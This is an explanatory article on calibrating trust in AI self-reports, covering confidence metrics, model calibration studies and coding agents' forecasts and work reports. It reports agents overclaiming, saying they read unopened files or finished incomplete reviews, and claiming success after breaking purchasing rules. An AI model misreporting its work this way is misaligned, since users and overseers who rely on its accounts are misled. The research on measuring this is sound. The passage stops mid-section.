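# Matching trust in AI self-reports to verified reliability

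## What does it mean to trust an AI's self-report to the right degree?

AI systems often make statements about themselves, called self-reports, and people act on them. For example, a chatbot might add "I'm fairly certain" to a date, or a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision) might end a job with a summary of its work. Trusting a self-report to the right degree means believing it as strongly as the record of similar self-reports warrants. That record comes from checking them against evidence other than the model's own word, and the share that pass is the verified reliability of that kind of self-report. Engineers who studied autopilots and ship navigation worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed, and statisticians who grade weather forecasts worked on another.

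Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a login fault. The agent returns a patch, a note that it ran the tests, and an estimate that the fix has a 90% chance of working. She can merge the patch at once or spend 15 minutes checking it. If she merges a broken patch, she will lose 100 minutes later tracing and undoing the damage. If she takes the estimate at face value, she should merge, because a 10% chance of losing 100 minutes is an expected loss of 10 minutes, less than the 15 minutes a check would take. But if the patches that this agent marks at 90% work only 60% of the time, the expected loss is 40 minutes and she should check. She cannot tell from the message alone how often such patches work.

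Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a real job of this sort. They asked separate runs of one model to estimate the chance that a bug fix would succeed. The estimates were 72% before any code was written, 78% midway through and 92% for the finished patch. A further run, told to look for bugs, still estimated 85%, but the patch failed.

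### Four kinds of self-report

The programmer received an estimate and a note about work done, and she would need different evidence to check each. Self-reports fall into four kinds, most usefully distinguished by the evidence that can verify them.

*Confidence in an answer* is a probability attached to a single reply, such as 80% that a treaty dates from 1648. Checking a few hundred replies given at 80% confidence against an answer key shows which ones were right and whether they make up about 80% of the total.

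*A forecast of success* estimates whether a whole attempt at a task will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues call it P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", and define it as the chance that an agent built on a given model completes a given task, conditional on the information available at the time. That information may be the task description alone, a partial run, or a finished but untested patch. A separate run of the same model makes the estimate, so "I" refers to the model rather than to the run that did the work. Only the outcome can verify the forecast, for instance whether the patch passes tests that the agent never saw.

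*An account of work done* is checked against a different standard, the agent's own log of actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in a final response, an action or level of completion that the evidence in the agent's own context contradicts, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. Applying this definition does not require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models sets of files to review, and in 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% ended in a message that either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap.

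Programmers rely on these accounts because they seldom follow each step of a long task. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also point out that an agent can give an accurate account of a task it didn't finish, or a false account of one it did.

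*A description of the model's own tendencies* is the hardest kind of self-report to check. "I rarely skip files" and "I would refuse that request" are claims about behaviour over many occasions, some of which have not happened, so one log cannot refute "rarely". To verify such a claim, a developer has to run the model many times, in conditions close enough to real use, and count how often it behaves as described.

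An AI's good record on one kind of self-report is weak evidence that it is reliable on another. An agent might accurately list the files it changed but be very bad at estimating whether the changes work.

### The chain from performance to action

Four steps lead from the agent's work to the programmer's decision: how well the agent actually performs, how confident it says it is, what the programmer comes to believe, and what the programmer then does. Something can go wrong at each step, and the remedies differ.

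Bad performance is the most obvious way an agent can fail, but it is the least troubling for trust. If an agent succeeds on three tasks in ten and reports a 30% chance of success on each, the programmer has the information she needs to decide whether to rely on it.

An AI's stated confidence can differ from its actual performance. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex estimate the chance that finished patches written by the same model worked, the estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked. Verbal claims can be wrong in the same way. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit it described, but the new code discarded every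 block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

The person can then form a belief that does not match the statement. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK a series of skin-lesion images, each with an AI's cancer score, a separate score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the regions that drove it. Some cases deliberately gave conflicting information, such as a cancer score of 98 out of 100 with a reliability score of only 11. For every case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought the system was. They struggled to distinguish the three. A researcher who asks about trust therefore cannot be certain which of the three the answer reflects, though this might be harmless if people trust a prediction exactly as much as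 they think it is accurate.

Finally, people don't always act on their beliefs. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who use AI at work. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese news report on the survey, 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always check it before committing it to a project. Sonar has an interest in that gap looking wide. The 48% also excludes developers who check often but not always, and 95% of those surveyed spend time reviewing or correcting AI code. And 88% use AI for prototypes, where a broken patch may do so little harm that skipping the check is the right choice. The more worrying figure is probably the 58% who use it in mission-critical services, though the survey results don't include how many of those developers skip the check there.

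Errors at different links can cancel. Suppose the agent marks its patches at 90% but only 60% of them work. If the programmer has learned to read 90% as 60%, she will still decide correctly. Correcting only the agent's error can then make her decisions worse for a while. If the agent's developer fixes the estimates so that patches marked at 90% do work 90% of the time, the programmer will spend 15 minutes each checking patches that don't need it, until she drops her old habit.

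### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary for describing human trust in AI self-reports comes from research on how operators use automated machinery. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research and describes two opposite failures, which engineers call misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a malfunctioning navigation system by relying on it for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

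Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Likewise, the programmer may trust the patch but check it anyway because she has a free afternoon, or doubt it but merge it because the release is due in five minutes.

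Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not of the person trusting it. Lee and See equate it with the system's capability, so trust beyond that capability is overtrust and trust below it is distrust. For self-reports, the relevant capability is verified reliability, which is narrower than skill at the task. An agent that is weak at its task but reports accurately deserves a good deal of trust in its reports, though very little in its work.

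They also define *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a superb system and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. Philosophers make a similar distinction. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a daughter. The programmer needs specificity because her agent's list of edited files and its forecast of success may merit very different amounts of trust.

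Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. Annette Baier ties trust to the goodwill of the trusted party. Katherine Hawley ties it to that party's commitments, which explains why people feel betrayed by a broken promise but not by a collapsed shelf. Karen Jones writes that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which leaves open the possibility of trusting a machine. Paul Faulkner distinguishes a thinner notion, predictive trust, which is relying on another party and believing that it will deliver. If the prediction fails, the truster has reason to feel disappointed but not betrayed. Predictive trust is enough for asking whether belief in a self-report matches its track record. It leaves out therapeutic trust, which people extend in the hope of making the trusted party more trustworthy.

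Keeping trust and reliance apart is easier in theory than in measurement. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), research on coding assistants tends to equate trust with the likelihood that a programmer accepts the generated code. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe the same habit more widely: researchers count how often users follow an AI's advice and link the count sometimes to trust and sometimes to appropriate reliance. (They also object that matching trust to trustworthiness presupposes a known right answer, which many real decisions lack.)

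Surveys suggest that measuring only how many people use AI misses how guarded their trust in it is. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polled about 30,900 people in 2026. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 65.9% use AI assistants and agents, while @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026) reports that 6.6% trust AI with important decisions. Nearly half trust it when they can verify its work.

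### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capability. Statisticians use it for the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which is what it means from here on. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the claims it marks at 80% are true. *Discrimination* is a separate measure of how well the stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

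Three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C assigns 95% to every answer.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% on 50, 30% on 50 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
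| C | 95% on all 100 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. To calculate it, we sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and find the gap in each group between the average stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Model A has one group, with 60% stated confidence and 60% of answers right, so its ECE is 0. Model B has two groups with no gap in either, so its ECE is also 0. Model C's gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

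*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Each model here has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For Model B, the right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and 750 are ties, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. For Models A and C, every pair is a tie, so both score 0.5, the same as guessing.

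The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. For Model A it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so a reader cannot tell from a single Brier score whether a model is badly calibrated or only discriminates poorly. Model C scores 0.1225 worse than A, which is the square of its calibration gap of 0.35. Model B scores 0.09 better than A, which is 0.3 squared, because each of its two confidence levels is 0.3 away from the overall accuracy of 60% and matches how often the model is right at that level.

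These differences affect how much time a programmer loses. Suppose the 100 answers are patches and, as before, each check takes her 15 minutes and each faulty patch she merges loses her 100. Assume also that a check always finds the fault. If she believes Model C, she expects to lose 5 minutes on each unchecked patch, so she merges them all, 40 fail, and she loses 4,000 minutes. If she believes Model A, she expects to lose 40 minutes on each unchecked patch, so she checks all 100, which takes 1,500 minutes. If she believes Model B, she checks the 50 patches marked at 30% and merges the rest, five of which fail, for a total of 1,250 minutes.

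Calibration thus provides most of the benefit in this example, since it keeps her from merging everything. But she can use Model A's reports only to decide whether checking is worthwhile in general, not which patches to check first. If she has time for only 50 of the 100 checks, she must choose patches at random and can expect to catch 20 of the 40 faults, whereas with Model B she would catch 35.

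Recalibration, the practice of adjusting stated confidence to fit past results, can turn Model C into Model A by replacing every 95% with 60%, but it cannot turn either into Model B because their numbers contain no information about which answers are weak. Kaddour and colleagues found almost the same problem in GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished patches. The estimates had an ECE of 0.42, which a standard rescaling reduced to 0.01. The AUROC before rescaling was 0.58, with a margin of error that included 0.5, and a rescaling that keeps the estimates in the same order does not change the AUROC. A programmer with the rescaled estimates would know that about a third of the patches work but have very little idea which ones.

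## How well does the confidence a model states match its accuracy?

On short factual questions, the stated confidence of the best recent language models is close to their accuracy, and it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The match is much worse on harder questions and unfamiliar material. It also depends on how researchers measure confidence, because different methods often give different results.

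### Five ways to measure a model's confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to read its *answer probabilities*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it computes a probability for every candidate before it picks the next one. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.10, a researcher can take 0.85 as its confidence in "Canberra". This requires access to the probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide. The probabilities also depend on the exact wording. The figure for "Canberra" drops if the model might have begun with "It's Canberra" instead, although the answer would be the same. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because the whole answer is one letter.

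A researcher can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) uses the term *P(True)* for the probability that the model replies "True". Reading P(True) directly also requires access to token probabilities, but a researcher with only a chat window can ask the model to report the figure in a second message. P(True) measures how the model rates a finished answer, which may differ from how likely it was to produce that answer.

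The simplest way to measure a model's stated confidence is to ask for a probability along with the answer, which works with any chatbot. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the position of this number determines what information it can be based on, so a number written before the model's reasoning cannot reflect that reasoning.

Models also hedge in ordinary prose, with phrases such as "almost certain" or "possibly". The researcher needs only the text, but she has to turn the phrases into numbers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gave models a fixed list of phrases and assigned each one the midpoint of a probability range. Free prose has no such list. If she reads "probably" as 70% and the model is right 85% of the time when it uses the word, either her conversion or the model's confidence could be wrong. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) instead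 inserts "possibly" or "certainly" into a factual statement and measures how the word changes the model's accuracy and calibration.

Someone checking a model's confidence can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. This requires access only to the model's text output, but it takes several times as much compute. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

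A model's stated confidence can differ considerably from the confidence calculated from its token probabilities for the same answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in four models. Each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

### Short factual questions

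In early work on large models, Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities models assigned to their answers were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam before the company trained it to act as an assistant, but matched less well afterwards. But most users never see these probabilities. Tian and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), found that the confidence levels assistants state can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), found that stated confidence was still often too high, though calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

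*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test, run in September 2026, of two much newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The test compared three measures of confidence: the number the model stated alongside its answer, the P(True) it reported in a second message, and the agreement between its answer and three more it gave to the same question. Excluding one question with a disputed answer, DeepSeek Flash got 90.9% of the remaining 99 right and Sonnet 5 got 91.9%.

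| Model | Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated number | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True) | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated number | 0.048 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True) | 0.075 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.144 | 0.790 | 0.148 |

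The stated numbers did well on every measure. If DeepSeek Flash had put 91% on every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.083, about twice the score its stated numbers got. But its P(True) averaged only 77.6%, far below the model's accuracy, and produced a worse Brier score than the constant 91% would have. P(True) still had a high AUROC, so recalibration could fix most of the problem.

Agreement was the worst at picking out errors, partly because three repeats allow only four possible scores, which creates many ties. The more serious problem is that models repeat their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight. More repeats may not help much. In one set of results in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence had a higher AUROC than agreement over ten samples for three of four models,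 including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.85 against 0.75).

Meyer and colleagues had only 17 wrong answers across both models, so a couple of unusual errors could shift the AUROC noticeably. Marking mistakes could also distort the results, because a correct answer given at 95% confidence looks like overconfidence if it is marked wrong. Automatic marking had failed seven correct answers, in one case because "Hazell" did not match "James Hazell", and the researchers corrected these by hand. But they rechecked only the apparent errors, so any wrong answer marked correct stayed in the data that way.

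Slightly rewording the request also changed the stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, either in different words or as the probability of being wrong. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. Someone who checks only the answers below 80% would therefore check a somewhat different set depending on how she phrased the request.

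### Harder questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions that make overconfidence easy. Some are spatial puzzles or exact calculations. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They kept the questions private, so that models could not have learned the answers in training, and gave them to 15 models three times each.

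A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, with an expected calibration error of 0.344, even though it got 55% of the questions right. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always do better than older ones. Flash-Lite, for example, scored worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

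ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because of its Brier score, but that score rewards discrimination and accuracy as well. By ECE, GPT-5 at its standard setting was marginally ahead (0.067 against 0.069). And Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied with Opus partly because it answered more questions correctly, 83% against 76%. Had each model simply stated its overall accuracy every time, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and Opus 0.182, so Opus's individual numbers added more information. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. That is encouraging for the top models, though one volunteer can't stand in for people in general.

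Models have much larger calibration errors on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI publishes a root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. In its August 2025 table, the top model got 25.3% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 50 points. University of Sydney (2026) figures identify this model as GPT-5. Most of the 33 models in the table had errors above 70 points.

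The way Scale AI chose the questions probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. It accepted an exact-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made up of only those 200 questions, it would be 80% confident and never right. The distortion should be smaller for later models that weren't used to select the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4% accuracy, but that score alone can't establish whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

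The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests the newest models on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which originally had 6,000 factual questions. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals carry no penalty. Scores run from −100 to 100, and the best in November 2025 was 4.8. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

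That is a large improvement, but it concerns the model's decision to answer, not the confidence it states. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from answering and none from refusing, so it should answer whenever *p* is above 50%. It therefore gains no points for distinguishing 55% from 95%.

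Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, according to the news site The Decoder, while Gemini 4 Argon's is 4% on the revised questions. A model can achieve a low rate by refusing to answer many questions. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model whose overall score was far below the top scores.

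### Long answers and unfamiliar subjects

A short answer usually contains one claim, so it is clear what the stated confidence refers to. A biography might contain ten. If each claim is independent and has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a model states 95% confidence in the biography, that figure could be accurate for a typical claim but far too high for the biography as a whole.

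Attaching a number to every claim removes that ambiguity, but the numbers may still be too high. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia. It marked 20 as contradicted, and the researchers overruled it on 15 of them. Of the 88 claims the articles could settle, 83 were supported and five were false. The average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the false ones. Confidence was lower for the false claims, as it should be, but a reader who saw 83% would have little reason to suspect an error. With only five false claims, this is weak evidence at most.

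On unfamiliar subjects, accuracy often falls more than confidence does. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy drops from 90% to 25%, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.65. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the ECE of stated confidence more than doubled between TriviaQA and another set of questions. For a Qwen model, it reached 0.66 on SimpleQA, the set with the lowest accuracy.

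Some models stay better calibrated than others. Across three sets of results in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Gemini 2.5 Flash's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed below 0.08. Sonnet's confidence stayed about right on average, but it became much less useful for finding the model's mistakes, with AUROC falling from 0.85 to 0.67.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes an extreme case of overconfidence in a game with hidden information. Before each move, models stated what they believed about the part of the game they couldn't see. When one model captured a piece with high stated confidence, its belief was correct in only 1 of 62 cases. Four other set-ups showed a weaker version of the same problem. The hidden facts may have been impossible to infer, since no predictor the researchers tried could reliably beat chance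 once the rules no longer determined the answer. If so, the wrong beliefs are understandable, but the model could still have reported low confidence.

### Does the number reflect anything inside the model?

People often revise their view of how well they did after attempting a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) tested whether four chatbots do the same. People and chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted the results of football games and Academy Awards, and identified sketches. Both groups estimated their scores before and after, and both were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, whereas the chatbots tended, if anything, to raise theirs. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified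 14.4.

Cash and colleagues collected their data over two years, and the models they tested are now old. They also asked each model to estimate its total score, and a model can misjudge its total while giving higher confidence ratings to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Still, the result raises the question of where a model's confidence estimates come from.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do". They work for or with a company building an alternative to language models. Small models often behave as this view predicts. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

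Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for evidence that models imitate expressions of confidence in their training data. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a confidence score. They estimated how strongly each text had influenced the model's output and compared the two groups pair by pair. In OLMo2-13B, the texts about the subject were more influential only 0.78 times as often as the texts about confidence. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42, so the evidence for imitation is mixed even within one family of models.

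A deeper problem is that this measure may reflect the wording of the request more than the model's reasons for choosing 90% over 60%. Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation without the model's stated number and got almost the same ratios, 0.75 and 1.41. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the result depends little on the number the model states.

The rival view is that the stated number reflects an evaluation the model has already made. Kumaran and colleagues, who all work for Google DeepMind, tested this mainly on the company's open model Gemma 3 27B by altering its activations, the internal values it computes at each token. They found information about confidence at the line break straight after the answer, before the model had to give a rating. When they copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence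 one, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking direct access to the question and answer at the final step made little difference, which suggests that the model had stored its evaluation earlier and was retrieving it.

The stored evaluation also contained information beyond the answer probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

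These experiments suggest that the stated confidence isn't just a stock phrase, because it depends on the particular answer. They don't rule out subtler imitation, in which a model learns to judge how plausible people would find an answer, stores that judgement at the line break and reports it later. Stated confidence can also be inaccurate even if it has an internal source. Gemma's had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly lower than the 0.75 that researchers got from its answer probabilities.

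In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations, to estimate how often the model would get each question right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted stated confidence, and the two relied on almost entirely different patterns in the activations. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it when it states a number. The different patterns are weaker evidence for this than they look, because two probes with unrelated weights can still give similar outputs if the activations they read are correlated.

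Comparing the accuracy of probes with that of stated numbers gives more direct evidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes nearly halved the calibration error on recall and logical reasoning, and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe fitted only to TriviaQA stayed calibrated on the new questions, where the stated numbers became much worse. Probes have an advantage because researchers fit them to a record of right and wrong answers. But a probe can only use information that is already in the activations, so at least some of the error must arise between the model's internal state and the number it writes.

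The gap may be narrower in the strongest models. Experiments like these require access to a model's weights, and the models tested had at most 27 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.94 on trivia, which leaves a probe much less room to do better, at least on questions that easy.

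## How accurate are AI agents' reports of their own work?

AI agents report on long jobs much less reliably than the best models answer trivia questions. Coding agents expect to succeed far more often than they do, and their estimates are nearly the same for jobs that succeed and jobs that fail. When they describe finished work, they often claim more than their logs support.

### Forecasts of success

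Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems that require changes to an average of about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and separate runs of the same model estimated the chance of success. Some of these runs saw only the task and the existing code, and others saw an attempt that was a quarter, half or three-quarters complete. Others reviewed the finished patch, some of them with instructions to look for bugs first.

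| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after ordinary review | Average estimate after bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The size of these gaps depends partly on task difficulty, since the same estimates would look better calibrated on easier tasks. The reviewers also had read-only access, so they could not see test results. An agent that can run its own tests might make better forecasts.

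Claude's and Gemini's estimates discriminated poorly, as GPT's did. After an ordinary review, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. Estimates made before work began were slightly better, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53, although the forecaster had less information.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident and less attentive to the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The first forecaster gave the agent a 45% chance of success because it would need to know the exact name of a setting it had no way to look up. The reviewer that saw the finished patch gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

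But 100 tasks are too few to show that early forecasts are better. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues report seven such intervals for forecasts before and after the work, and only one lies wholly above 0.5. The data are consistent with these forecasts being either worthless or moderately useful.

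Estimates made during the work were no more helpful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its true success rate. The drop was slightly larger on jobs that succeeded (46 points) than on jobs that failed (38). If the programmer had cancelled jobs whenever Claude's confidence fell sharply, she would have thrown away good work at least as often as bad.

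### Why looking for bugs helps

A reviewer asked to judge whether a patch is correct tends to look for signs that it is. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a failed one-line patch that was supposed to add a book identifier to a library's search results. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct because the new line resembled the lines around it. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further and lowered the estimate to 25% after finding that a later function would drop the identifier.

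Bug-hunting improved calibration for all three models. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Bug-hunting also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

However, GPT's estimates fell by almost as much on patches that worked (11 points) as on patches that failed (12 points). The programmer could have got almost the same result by subtracting 12 points from every ordinary estimate. This improves calibration because the ordinary estimates were too high, but it doesn't help her find the broken patches. The standard rescaling mentioned earlier corrected GPT's calibration far better, but it requires a record of past successes and failures, which asking an agent to look for bugs does not.

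Bug-hunting may have helped the other two models distinguish broken patches from working ones. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on broken ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. If bug-hunting had no such effect, differences this large would still arise by chance about 9% of the time for Claude and 18% for Gemini, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The models tended to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from a different model may not catch them. Before the work began, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points.

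Agents can be just as overconfident outside software development. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 jobs in a fictional company's business software, such as filling customer orders within a budget. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had followed the rules. One agent, which had to buy only from American suppliers, picked companies with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names. The researchers note that the software returns an error when code is malformed but usually accepts an order that breaks company policy, so an agent that treats the absence of errors as success will miss the mistake. Ivanov and colleagues don't report how many of the success claims were false, so their examples don't show how common the problem is.

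### Claims to have read every file

Predicting whether a patch will work is difficult, but an agent should find it much easier to report which files it has opened, because its log records them. Smyth and colleagues built a test, OverclaimBench, to measure how often agents report this correctly. It has five jobs: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release some payment software, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team based on 519 documents. Each of the commercial models can process all the files for any one job at once.

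Twelve models did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the jobs on security grounds. This gave 1,140 runs. The instructions asked each agent to explain what its review had covered and didn't pressure it to claim success.

Smyth and colleagues count a file as *touched* if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file. Opening the file or searching its contents can produce such a line, but listing its name can't. The rule is lenient, because one line is enough even if the file has several hundred lines. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in the 67.9% of runs mentioned earlier. In 17.8% of the runs where agents touched every file, they read less than half of the text.

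A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the final reports from the incomplete runs:

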